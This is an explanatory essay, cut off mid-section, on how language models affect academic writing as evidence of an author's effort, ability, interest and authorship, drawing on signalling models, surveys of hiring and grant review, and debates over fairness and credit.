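# Academic writing as evidence of effort after language models, and how credit and incentives might adapt

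## What academic writing was taken to prove

Academic writing is the prose in which researchers report their work and apply for money, posts and degrees. Universities, funders and journals read it for its content, but they have also long treated it as evidence about the author. A clear, well-organised paper or proposal suggested that its author knew the subject and had worked hard on it. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, now produce such writing with little effort from the author. Some researchers conclude that the text has lost its value as evidence. Others reply that effort in writing should never have counted. Who is right depends on what readers inferred from the text and whether those inferences were sound.

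### Who reads what, and what they decide

The credit system of research, meaning the rules and habits that turn research work into jobs, promotion, grants and reputation, relies mostly on four kinds of document.

A journal or conference editor usually sends a submitted paper to two or three volunteer reviewers from the field, then accepts or rejects it. Years later, promotions depend on the published papers. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Research outputs are among the criteria in 97% of them, after weighting for the number of researchers in each country. The number of publications is a criterion in 62%, and a judgement of their quality without metrics in only 28%. Written policies are an imperfect guide to what committees do, but these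 suggest that many committees rely on the reading that journal reviewers did long before.

A grant proposal has fewer readers. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, at least three reviewers read each application, which NIH officials say is the legal minimum. They write critiques and give scores. NIH's *Information for Reviewers* explains that a panel then discusses the stronger applications and settles a final score, before a second level of review and a funding decision. In 2026 panels have discussed only 30–35% of applications, down from about half, because of a backlog that UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* traces to the 2025 lapse in federal funding. For the other two thirds, the first level of review consists only of the assigned reviewers' assessments of the document.

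At NIH, the written plan also now counts for more relative to the applicant's standing. According to MLO's *NIH revises grant review process to improve focus on scientific merit*, reviewers since January 2025 have scored a project's importance and its rigor and feasibility, but only check whether expertise and resources are sufficient. In *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026), NIH proposed withholding overall numerical scores from the officials who choose among proposals. Those officials would then rely more on the reviewers' written critiques.

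Applicants for academic jobs send several documents. Peña-Castillo and Meruvia-Pastor (2026), in *Ten simple rules for preparing a job application for an academic position*, looked at 15 advertisements for faculty posts in ten countries. All of them asked for a CV, 80% for a cover letter, 67% for some research material such as a research statement or sample publications, and 60% for something about teaching. A hiring committee of academics reads the documents and decides whom to interview. Most applicants are rejected at this stage, and at Peña-Castillo and Meruvia-Pastor's own university 10 to 15 pass the first screening. Fernandes, Sarabipour and colleagues (2020), in *A survey-based analysis of the academic job market*, surveyed 15 committee members, nearly all of them in the life sciences at US research universities. Two thirds typically saw more than 200 applicants per post, and committees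 invited between five and eight to visit.

A thesis goes to a small group of examiners, who recommend whether the university should award the degree. In many countries doctoral examiners also question the candidate in person, so they can compare the candidate's answers with the text. Journal reviewers almost never question an author in person, and hiring committees interview only the few applicants they have shortlisted from written applications.

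### Five inferences from one text

A reader of any of these documents may conclude that the author put in effort, is capable, or wants this particular job or grant. The reader may also conclude that the research is good, or that the named author did the work. People tend to conflate these conclusions when they say that a text "shows" something, but they rest on different features of the text, and a language model affects them differently.

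Of the things academic writing was taken to prove, effort was the one inferred most directly from the prose. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, describes the research paper as a kind of proof of work, in which polish was a sign of months of labour. von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists and found that an average grant proposal took the lead applicant 116 hours and the co-applicants another 55. They also found that the hours were unrelated to whether the proposal won funding, so reviewers either did not detect effort or did not reward it. Writing was only part of the work of applying. In the surveys behind *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, applicants spent 30% of their time on the main case for support, 14% on background reading and preliminary data analysis, and 14% on the research design.

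Academic writing was taken to prove ability when the author could not have written it without knowing the subject. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses the term "mental proof" for observable actions that certify something unobservable about a mind, such as doing what a person without the relevant knowledge could hardly do. A research statement works like this when it sets out hypotheses, specific aims and the equipment the work would need, which is roughly what *Obtaining a faculty position in STEM at a research-intensive institution* advises applicants to include. The committee members surveyed by Fernandes and colleagues gave the research proposal substantial weight, and several mentioned otherwise competitive candidates whose proposals were underdeveloped.

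A tailored application was taken to show interest in the post. Tomaska and Nosek (2018), in *Ten simple rules for writing a cover letter*, treat the letter as a first-stage filter that a generic text is likely to fail, and Peña-Castillo and Meruvia-Pastor report that a letter apparently meant for another institution leads almost directly to rejection. The same reasoning applies outside universities. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, explains that freelancers on an online job site are tempted to paste the same text into every bid if they have no special fit, so a bid that answers the particular job suggests that the worker has read the posting and can do the work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that effort predicted the strength of a written bid on that site before language models arrived.

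Prose is only indirect evidence of a study's quality, but Kostakos says reviewers have treated clear prose as a proxy for clear thought, and thorough description as a proxy for thorough method. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) call writing a "very imperfect" proxy, but say it could work because discoveries come out of years of refinement, so an author who can state one precisely has probably taken care over it.

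The names at the top of a paper have never fully shown who did the work, but readers examine this inference least because the names seem to settle it. Lim and colleagues found that 46% of promotion policies included author order among their criteria and 26% included authors' roles, yet author order means different things in different fields. In many life sciences the senior researcher is listed last, while mathematicians tend to list names alphabetically. Language models now contribute to papers too, but journals' authorship rules don't allow them to be listed as authors. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that nobody can tell afterwards whether a result was a person's idea or a machine's output.

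One of these inferences can fail while others still hold. Suppose a chemist runs a careful experiment and has a language model write it up. Readers can no longer judge from the prose how hard she worked on the writing, but the data are as good as they were, and another laboratory can still repeat the experiment. If a model produces a correct mathematical proof and a student signs it, a reader who checks the proof learns that the result is sound but almost nothing about the student. Readers of a machine-written cover letter may learn nothing from it about how much the applicant wants the post, but the publication list in the same file is as accurate as before.

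### When a text is informative

A signal is something a reader can observe and use to infer something hidden, such as an author's ability. It is informative when able and less able people send it at different rates, because seeing it then changes the reader's estimate.

Suppose 100 people apply for a post and 20 of them are able. Before opening a single file, the committee should put the chance that any given applicant is able at 20%. Now suppose that 80% of the able applicants send a strong research statement, and 20% of the others do. That makes 16 strong statements from the 20 able applicants and 16 from the remaining 80. The chance that the author of a strong statement is able is therefore

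16 / (16 + 16) = 50%.

A weak statement is informative too. Of the 68 people who send one, only 4 are able, or about 6%.

Then everyone gets access to a tool that writes strong statements, and 95% of both groups send one. The committee now holds 19 strong statements from able applicants and 76 from the others, and the chance becomes

19 / (19 + 76) = 20%,

which is where the committee started. A shortlist of ten, drawn at random from the strong statements, would have held five able people on average before the change and would hold two after it.

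The collapse happens because both groups send strong statements at equal rates, and has little to do with the higher standard of writing. If the tool had helped only the able, so that all 20 of them sent strong statements while the others stayed at 20%, a strong statement would have meant a 56% chance of ability, higher than before. If the able rose to 95% and the others only to 60%, the figure would be 28%, a much weaker signal but still a useful one. When less able people are more likely to send a strong text, it should lower the reader's estimate of the sender's ability. Kusumegi and colleagues report such a reversal for one measure of prose in preprints, papers that authors post publicly before peer review.

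The claim that language models have made academic text uninformative depends on two rates, and testing it requires measuring both. The usual explanation for why the rates once differed is that a strong text took able people less effort to write. The arithmetic holds whatever the explanation, and it applies separately to each of the five inferences, because people who work hard, people who are able and people who want the post are three different groups.

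### Why readers relied on prose

Hiring committees and reviewers knew that a paper's writing could be better or worse than its research. They still treated good writing as evidence of good research because they could read a paper in minutes, while checking the research behind it took days or longer.

Faculty hiring committees receive too many applications to work through each applicant's papers and check whether the results hold. The biology department at the University of Washington typically received between 500 and 1,000 applications for a post, according to *Searching for the one* (Groll, 2017), and asked each applicant for two 200-word statements, one on research plans and one on fit with the department. In the search described in *Proactive strategies for an inclusive faculty search process*, 585 people applied, and six faculty members divided the files so that two of them read each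 one, an average of 195 files per reader. They read the cover letter first, then three statements, and then the CV.

Checking a single paper is slow even for specialists. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who had a backlog of machine-written research to examine, allowed three working days for each item and thought that was more likely too low than too high. They also cite earlier evidence that ordinary review involves little checking. When researchers deliberately inserted errors into manuscripts, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them. In a 2018 study of 204 papers from the journal *Science*, investigators who asked the authors for data and code could reproduce the results of only 26%. Reviewers would have discovered this much earlier if they had insisted on reproducing results before accepting a paper, but journals have never asked volunteers to spend that much time. Kusumegi and colleagues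 call writing a shortcut for screening research, and a shortcut can be sensible even when it is often wrong, as long as it is informative and the alternative is no screening at all.

### What language models can now draft

*AI for Auto-Research*, a May 2026 survey of automated research, describes writing tools ranging from grammar and citation aids to systems that generate entire papers. It ranks writing as the most commercially mature and most ethically contested part of the field.

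Researchers can use a model lightly, to correct text they have written, or more heavily, to write the whole paper from their research. *PaperOrchestra* (2026) presents a system for the heavier use, which builds a manuscript from materials the user provides. In 180 blind comparisons, eleven researchers in AI preferred its papers to those of two other AI systems, but they still preferred the human-written originals overall.

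Other systems also do the research. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), went from idea through code to finished manuscript with no human editing. Its developers submitted three of the manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, which sets a lower bar than the main conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 is a weak accept. It would very likely have appeared at the workshop if the developers had not withdrawn it, as they had planned to do with any machine-written paper that got through. In medicine, ten experts scored 20 manuscripts for *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) without knowing which were machine-made. They praised the machine's papers for clear presentation but gave them middling marks for logical coherence and experimental design, which should worry readers who take clear writing as a sign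 of sound research.

Language models do not always write well. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers who wrote two human papers reviewed AI agents' attempts at the same problems. They rejected both attempts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and one reviewer found the writing "dense and heavily hedged". Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced, and that a different system using the same model wrote 33 papers that human reviewers judged to be on a par with accepted conference papers. That system's own builders reported the result for the 33 papers, which covered problems where a program could score the answer.

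The two researchers ran their own experiment with models that anyone could buy in September 2026, mainly GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and access to the literature, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents had written 22 complete paper drafts in optimization and physical science. The agents also searched the literature, checked proofs and, in several cases, simulated a referee report and revised the draft in response. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but no human has yet read most of the material.

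A 200-word statement of research plans takes little work by comparison. Peña-Castillo and Meruvia-Pastor advise job applicants to use language models for grammar and spelling but not to write documents from scratch, partly because an experienced reader finds machine-written text "remarkably easy to spot". They base this claim on serving on about a dozen faculty searches and offer no test of it, and a committee that misses a machine-written letter has no way of finding out.

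## The case that cheap text has broken the evidence

The argument that language models have destroyed the value of academic text as evidence is mainly about effort. When a strong research statement took weeks to write, only some applicants found it worth the trouble, and a committee could draw conclusions about those who did. If a statement takes a minute, anyone might as well send one. Kostakos makes this argument informally by comparing a paper to a proof of work. Wojtowicz and DeDeo develop it more fully, building on older ideas from economics and biology.

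They start from the fact that people often gain by misdescribing themselves. An applicant who wants the job will say she is able whether or not she is, so a committee can't learn anything from the claim alone. Reputation, social norms and the threat of punishment keep many claims honest, but they do little when the applicant is a stranger. She has to do something that would not have been worth doing if her claim were false. A research statement can be such a costly signal, one that stays reliable because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality than for people who have it.

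### Degrees, gazelles and used cars

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out what an employer can learn from an applicant's education. In his example, some workers produce work worth 1 and others work worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

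Reaching *y\** raises a worker's wage by 1, so the less productive workers don't bother if *y\** is above 1. The same education costs the more productive workers half as much, so it is worthwhile for them as long as *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, and each new round of hiring confirms the employer's rule. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, and it is informative only because it costs productive people less. Spence argues that no signal can last without such a cost difference.

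The biologist Amotz Zahavi applied similar reasoning to animals in 1975 to explain traits that seem to harm their owners, such as the peacock's tail. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of Thomson's gazelles, which leap high into the air when wild dogs are near. Leaping wastes energy, but dogs are more likely to chase the gazelles that leap less. Stafford takes a condition from this literature: faking a signal must be harder than sending it honestly. Difficulty alone is not enough, because a form that takes every applicant 100 hours, regardless of ability, mostly shows who had 100 hours to spare.

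*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what can happen when buyers have no signal of quality. Owners of used cars know how good their cars are, but buyers don't. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. Cutting the price doesn't help, because owners of the better remaining cars then stop selling too. No car sells at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

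Akerlof extended the point to workers, arguing that a school has to certify their natural talents before a company can justify using them. An academic search rarely collapses like the car market, because the university usually appoints somebody. But if a committee judges every unknown applicant by the average of the group, it will undervalue the best of them, giving them more reason to take their work elsewhere.

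### The cost model in numbers

Suppose a strong research statement takes an able applicant 2 units of time and trouble and a less able one 6, and that being thought able by the committee is worth 4 of the same units to any applicant. An able applicant gains 4 − 2 = 2 by writing the statement, while a less able one would end up with 4 − 6 = −2 and so doesn't write it. In the earlier pool of 100 applicants, 20 of them able, the committee would receive 20 strong statements, all from able people.

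The signal works because the prize lies between the two costs. Nobody would write for a prize below 2, and everybody would for a prize above 6.

If AI brings both costs close to zero, the signal fails for any prize of meaningful value, because all 100 applicants send strong statements and the committee learns nothing from them. If AI only halves the costs, to 1 and 3, writing is still three times as hard for less able applicants, and the signal still works for prizes between 1 and 3. It fails for a prize of 4, because a less able applicant now gains 4 − 3 = 1 by writing.

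| | Cost to an able applicant | Cost to a less able applicant | Prizes for which only the able write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 6 | 2 to 6 |
| AI halves both costs | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| AI brings both costs near zero | about 0 | about 0 | none worth having |
| AI halves both costs, committee asks for twice the text | 2 | 6 | 2 to 6 |

High-stakes decisions therefore lose the signal first. A small travel grant worth 2.5 to the applicant is within the range both before and after the halving, while a permanent post worth 4 or 5 is within it only before. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe this as a cap on the benefits that can depend on a signal. For very small prizes, between 1 and 2, the halving creates a signal, because previously nobody bothered to write. This helps universities and funders little, since they most want good evidence when the post is permanent or the grant is large.

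The effort required varies from one real applicant to the next instead of taking just two values, so a real signal would weaken gradually as prizes rose or that effort fell. The argument also assumes that readers can't tell assisted writing from unassisted. When they can, they seem to discount it roughly in proportion to the effort saved. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments in which people found an apology less sincere if its author had relied heavily on AI, but not if the author had used it only to correct spelling and grammar.

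Signals of interest work a little differently because applicants differ in how much they would benefit. Suppose two equally able applicants would each need 2 units of effort to write a tailored cover letter. One badly wants the post and values it at 4 units, while the other sees it as a fallback and values it at 1.5. Only the first writes the letter. If AI halves the effort to 1 unit, both write it, so the letter no longer shows who wants the post more, even though AI helped both equally.

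Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI also weakens text as proof of knowledge, because someone who can write a good prompt can now produce text that once required much wider knowledge, although a questioner can still test what that person knows.

### Asking for more text

A committee could restore the signal by requiring more pages, but it would also have more to read. If AI has halved the effort a page takes, requiring twice as many pages brings the effort back to 2 and 6, and the signal works again at a prize of 4. In the faculty search with 195 files per reader, that would be like reading 390. Applicants would also lose all the effort that AI had saved them. And if a page takes almost no effort to produce, no length that anyone would read is enough to restore the signal.

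Requiring more text is a worse repair if AI helps less able applicants more. Say a statement now takes an able applicant 1 unit of effort and a less able one 1.5. To deter less able applicants from seeking a prize worth 4 units, the committee has to ask for about 2.7 times as much text (4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7). An able applicant then puts in about 2.7 units, more than the 2 she put in before AI existed.

Two economic models reach this result without any change in committees' rules, because able people choose to produce more to stand out. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds that the extra signalling can outweigh what AI saves, leaving people worse off overall even when readers still learn exactly who is able. AI companies may have little reason to prevent this, because in his model a company can profit from making its tool better for less able customers, which leads able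 customers to buy more help to keep their lead.

In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Unless that output is very cheap, the most able workers work harder than they did before AI. In settings like education, where the submitted work has no market value of its own, nobody gains from access to AI as long as employers can still tell workers apart. The amount of work people submit grows without limit as AI gets cheaper. Neither model includes the effort of reading it all, so both probably understate the problem for a hiring committee.

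### Outsiders

Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the damage to fall mostly on people without reputations or connections, because they relied most on writing as a signal. They describe a student in a developing country with no working system of accreditation. A thoughtful email to a busy professor once showed ability and motivation, and could lead to mentoring or training. If anyone can produce the same email with a short prompt, the professor has little reason to answer, though a student from a well-known university can still cite that affiliation.

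A simple calculation shows how this would affect a shortlist. Suppose that before reading the statements, the committee gives an outsider a 20% chance of being able, based on the rest of her file, and an insider a 50% chance, based on her references and past posts. As before, 80% of able people and 20% of the others send strong statements. The committee's estimates are then as follows.

| | Strong statement | Weak statement | Statement uninformative |
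|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Outsider | 50% | 6% | 20% |

As long as statements are informative, an outsider with a strong statement ranks above an insider with a weak one, but once they stop being informative, every insider ranks above every outsider. The estimate for a strong writer falls by 30 percentage points in both groups, but the insider still has a good chance of an interview.

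Wojtowicz and DeDeo offer no data for this prediction, and it leaves out outsiders for whom the old signal took too much effort. An able researcher writing in her third language might have needed 5 units of effort for a statement that took a native speaker 2, so she would not have written it for a prize worth 4. If AI cuts her effort to 1, she can compete for the first time, although the committee may by then be ignoring statements. So AI could hurt outsiders who wrote well and help those who didn't, and we can't tell from the model alone which group is larger.

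### When AI makes text more informative

Cost matters less when everyone has to submit a statement anyway and the texts differ only in quality. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright model this situation in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. They treat the quality of a text as a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise.

In this model, the reader wants to know the author's expertise but sees only the overall quality of the text. If AI improved every text by the same amount, the reader could allow for that and lose nothing, so easier writing does no harm by itself. The harm arises because AI helps some authors more than others, and the reader doesn't know how much it helped any particular one.

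The result depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost, which measures whether experts tend to gain more from AI than other people (positive) or less (negative). In the paper's illustration, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the text accounts for half of the variation in expertise. With AI and a covariance of *c*, the formulas in the paper imply that it accounts for

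(1 + *c*)² / (4 + 2*c*).

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, *c* is 0 and the share falls to a quarter. At *c* = −0.5, where AI helps non-experts more, it falls to about 8%. Once *c* passes about 0.62, text becomes more informative than it was before AI, because the gap between experts' and non-experts' writing grows enough to outweigh the added noise. A very negative covariance could also make text informative, because readers could treat polish as evidence against expertise. The three researchers think this is less likely, since AI would have to do almost nothing for experts while greatly improving everyone else's writing.

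They also estimated the covariance from 2023 experiments in which people wrote job applications and business pitches with and without ChatGPT. It was slightly negative overall, at −0.012. It was −0.034 among writers from English-speaking countries but +0.056 among writers from other countries, which means AI helped the experts more in the second group. The researchers suggest that experts with limited English still know the vocabulary of their field and can use it to steer the model.

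The kind of task probably matters too. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill suggested that AI tends to favour non-experts when many people already score near the maximum on a test. When there is more room to improve, experts could use AI to pull ahead. The paper describes an informal demonstration in which a trained artist and a science presenter each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the pictures blind. The generator helped the artist more than the presenter, because she knew how to describe techniques and styles.

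A 200-word statement of research plans gives strong applicants little room to do better than the rest. A department might learn more by setting an open-ended research problem and encouraging applicants to use AI. This only works while an expert's guidance improves the result. Cowgill cited mathematics as another case where a trained person gets more out of AI, but added that the models might by now be good enough to solve the problem for anyone. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents drafted whole papers without any scientific ideas from a human. If an expert and a beginner can both get a good paper that way, a department can learn little about either of them from the paper.

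### Skill in directing an AI

Cowgill and his co-authors assume that employers want experts rather than people who are good at using AI, and they accept that this may change. A department whose staff do much of their research with AI agents might well want to hire someone who directs them skilfully. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, who showed in 2019 that when a signal becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals less about the quality it used to track and more about people's skill at manipulating it. If the job requires that second skill, the signal is still useful as a measure of it.

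Some evidence suggests that careful use of AI helps applicants. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined cover letters on a freelance job site that offered workers an AI writing tool. Most workers submitted the AI's draft with minimal changes, but the same worker was more likely to get a job when they spent longer editing. Because this compares each worker's applications with their own other applications, it can't show that some people are better editors than others. Workers may have edited more when they wanted a job more or suited it better, in which case editing time is evidence of interest or fit, though a hiring committee doesn't see it.

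In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) consider how a department should judge an applicant with an enormous number of papers. In their model, applicants choose between deep study of their field, which takes a lot of effort, and shallow study with AI, which takes little effort and leaves them without real understanding. Recruiters see only how many papers each applicant has and whether she passes an imperfect test, such as an interview.

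In one version of the model, only applicants with high potential who rely on AI can reach the highest level of output. A department that sees such a long publication list can therefore infer that the applicant has high potential but doesn't understand her field. If the department values papers for their own sake enough to hire her anyway, applicants with high potential stop studying deeply, because AI gets them the job without effort.

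Pal and Park build this conclusion into their assumptions. Their model includes no one who both understands the field and uses AI to produce a great deal, though many real researchers might do both. They also assume that extreme output requires high potential. But Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents ran on paid subscriptions, so a long list of papers may show who could pay for more agents. Skill in directing AI is useful evidence only if it makes a visible difference to the finished work, and that difference may shrink as the models need less direction.

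### What the old signal cost

People who had to send a signal can benefit from losing it. In Spence's example, with half of the workers in each group and an education requirement of 1.5, the more productive workers earn 2 and spend 0.75 on education, leaving 1.25. The less productive workers earn 1. If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off. The more productive workers still get the education because, once employers expect it, they would earn only 1 without it.

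Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that AI could improve matters in some cases by destroying a signal like this, but they leave open which ones. Spence's example leaves out any benefit from matching people to the right jobs, which is why universities and funders select people at all. A funder's loss depends on how much long proposals improved its choices, and on whether that improvement was worth the time applicants spent writing them.

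## The case that writing effort should never have counted

Some academics don't regret that writing no longer signals effort. They say a text's worth never depended on how hard it was to write, or that much of the effort only reflected how well the author knew English. Others say academic papers had become so formulaic that machines were bound to end up writing them. These complaints often appear together, but they have different implications for a university or funder that can no longer rely on prose as evidence.

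### Effort is not value

Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, advises journal editors to judge the prose itself. If it falls below the standard for research, they should reject the paper without sending it to reviewers, and they needn't mention AI. Munger applies this policy to a special issue he is editing, where authors may use AI at every stage as long as they verify the output and it is good.

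Munger guesses that putting a paper through review takes about 20 times as long as rejecting it on sight. If so, an editor could reject 100 bad papers in the time it takes to put five through review. But editors can only reject bad papers that quickly if the papers are also badly written. Munger finds that a model asked for a whole manuscript in one prompt often writes poorly, so for now editors can spot careless authors by their prose. Once the prose improves, editors will have to look for faults in the research instead, which takes much longer. Munger does care somewhat about where a text came from, since he would also consider running every article through an AI detector in the short run.

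The philosopher Peter Singer takes the principle further in a November 2026 column for Project Syndicate. He thinks journals exist to advance knowledge by publishing the best work in a field. If the best available reviewers agree that a machine-written article meets that standard, he sees no reason to reject it, as long as the person submitting it is open about their role. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published a mostly AI-written article in August 2026 to start a debate about the nature of scholarship. The legal scholar John McGinnis defends AI-assisted legal research on grounds similar to Singer's, arguing that "unaided labor is a means, not the end" (quoted in Sag, 2026, *The unwritten and the unread*).

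Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, points out that many journals already hide authors' names from reviewers because the names are irrelevant to the merits of the work. Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, thinks a journal needs a named person to vouch for the claims and sources and face the consequences if they are false, whoever or whatever drafted the text.

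These arguments work well when the text itself is the product. A correct proof is useful to readers however little work went into it. But a committee reads a cover letter only to learn about the applicant, so it can't judge the letter on content alone. A grant proposal falls in between, because the plan may be good whoever wrote it, but the funder also needs someone able to carry it out.

Schuklenk leaves it to funders and to hiring and promotion committees to decide who deserves credit. Many of those committees rely on lists of journal publications, so if journals stop asking who did the work, perhaps nobody will. If effort is not value, it is fairly harmless to an editor choosing articles that writing no longer shows effort, but that principle doesn't help a committee decide whom to hire, promote or fund.

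Even the editor needs some way to decide what deserves a close reading. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who made it. But readers have limited time and often can't check details outside their specialty, so it helps them to know that an expert chose the words and didn't just approve them afterwards. One commenter realised they had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human would make sense if they worked at it, and that they didn't assume this of a passage by an AI.

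Another commenter, Dale Miller, objected that publication in a leading journal is already such strong evidence of quality that human authorship adds little further evidence. This may be true for the journal's readers, but its reviewers have to read the paper before anyone has vouched for it.

### The price of good English

The fairness objection is that judging scientists by their prose was unfair to those who didn't grow up speaking English. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (Ramírez-Castañeda, 2020) reports that about 98% of scientific publications are in English, and most scientists who grew up speaking another language have to work harder to read and write them.

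Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, measured some of this extra work by surveying researchers of eight nationalities. Among those who had published only one paper in English, people from countries with moderate English proficiency took a median of 47% longer than native speakers to read a paper in English, and people from countries with low proficiency took 91% longer. Both groups read papers in their first language faster than native English speakers read papers in English, so the gap comes from the language, not from slower reading in general.

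*Science over language* (2024) reports that scientists from countries with low English proficiency also take 51% more time to write an article. They are 12.5 times as likely as native speakers to be asked to improve their English during revision, and language-related rejections are 2.6 times as frequent. These figures are self-reported, and authors may blame the language for a rejection that had other causes. But the article also cites evidence that reviewers and editors tend to rate the science itself lower when the English is below native fluency.

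A signal can be unfair in this way and still be informative. Imagine again 100 applicants, 20 of them able, but now half of the able applicants and half of the others write in a second language. Among native speakers, 80% of the able and 20% of the others send strong statements, as before. Among second-language writers, the rates are 40% and 10%.

| | Able, strong statement | Able, weak statement | Others, strong statement | Others, weak statement |
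|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Second-language writers | 4 | 6 | 4 | 36 |

Of the 24 people who send strong statements, 12 are able. That is the same 50% as in the original example, so the committee would notice nothing wrong. But if it rejects everyone with a weak statement, it turns away eight able people, six of whom write in a second language.

Critics also say that the old signal favored applicants who had coaching, for instance from an experienced supervisor who knows what committees like to read. This is plausible, since so many published guides explain how to write an application, but researchers have measured the effect of coaching much less than the effect of language. Paid editing is another form of help, and Fourie (2026) notes in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that editors charge in the currencies of rich countries, which makes their help more expensive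 for researchers elsewhere.

People who make the fairness argument can agree that fluent prose has lost its value as evidence, and many would welcome the loss. They can also point out that the loss isn't uniform, since the results of Cowgill and his co-authors suggest that AI may make texts by writers from non-English-speaking countries more informative. A university that banned AI to restore the old signal would also restore the language penalty.

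AI alone does not make the competition fair, because access to the tools is also unequal. Fourie cites work showing that weak infrastructure and expensive internet keep many researchers in Africa from using them. Language is only part of the disadvantage. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (2025), which draws on a survey of 908 environmental scientists, found that women and researchers from lower-income countries also published fewer English-language papers than colleagues with similar experience in the same discipline.

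### A fault that was already there

Kerimoğlu (2026), in *The Ghost of the Author*, argues that language models could take over scientific writing so easily because it had already become mechanical. Most empirical papers follow the same sequence of introduction, methods, results and discussion. The format began as a convenience, but in his account it became part of a loop:

1. Standard papers are easy to count and compare, so universities and funders base their assessments on numbers of papers and citations.
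2. Researchers who need jobs learn to write whatever scores well, which makes papers more alike.
3. Language models train on those papers and can reproduce the format at almost no cost.
4. Researchers use the models to produce still more standard papers, and writing that doesn't fit becomes harder to publish.

Kerimoğlu cites estimates that researchers now publish about five million articles a year and that output has grown fivefold since the 1980s. He sees people who publish more than a hundred papers in a year as responding rationally to a system that rewards quantity. His remedies include more secure academic jobs, changes to the economics of publishing, and promotion rules that credit essays and theoretical work alongside standard articles.

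This essay is theoretical, and the loop is a hypothesis. It explains why models write passable journal articles, but not why they also write passable cover letters, which have no such format and which nobody counts. Kerimoğlu also hopes that original, interdisciplinary and narrative writing will be hard for AI to replace. The article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* makes this less certain, although the journal published it to provoke debate. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents also chose their own scientific ideas, so originality may not protect writing from replacement either.

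Leonhard Dobusch makes a similar case in *GenAI is not breaking academia. It highlights what was already broken* (2026), but without Kerimoğlu's critique of academic capitalism. He cites a study of one Australian funding round, on which researchers spent about 550 working years. Each new proposal took 38 working days and 21% of proposals succeeded, so each success took roughly 180 working days. He also cites a 2016 simulation of journal reviewing in which outcomes soon resembled a random walk as submissions grew.

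Dobusch thinks the effort of writing was the last thing keeping these arrangements bearable, and that AI has removed it. Even if a long proposal revealed nothing about its author, having to write one limited how many people applied. On this view, losing that limit matters a good deal, because reviewers who were already bad at choosing among applications now receive more of them. Kerimoğlu also accepts that machines can now produce the text. Neither he nor Dobusch would want to make writing hard again, since they think the old system rewarded the wrong things.

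### Writing as practice in thinking

One reply to all of these critics is that writing may have been one of the ways people developed ability, even if it was poor evidence of that ability. Sag compares writing to lifting heavy things, where using a machine is a good idea at work but defeats the purpose in a gym.

Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, separates the quality of today's manuscript from the judgement its author will have next year, and argues that AI can improve the first while weakening the second. The effect depends on what the author delegates. Asking a model to improve the English of an argument she has already worked out is different from asking it what the argument should be.

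#### More versions to choose from

Fourie first treats writing as a search for the best version of an argument. Each version takes some hours to produce and some to check against the evidence. The number an author can try is

versions = total hours / (hours to produce one + hours to check one).

In his example, an author has 40 hours, and each version takes seven hours to produce and one to check, so she can try five versions. If AI cuts production to one hour and checking still takes one, she can try 20.

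Writing more versions improves the best one, but each added version helps less. If the quality of each version were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of five would score 0.83 on average and the best of 20 would score 0.95. If drafting took no time, the hour needed to check each version would still limit the number to 40, and the best would score 0.98.

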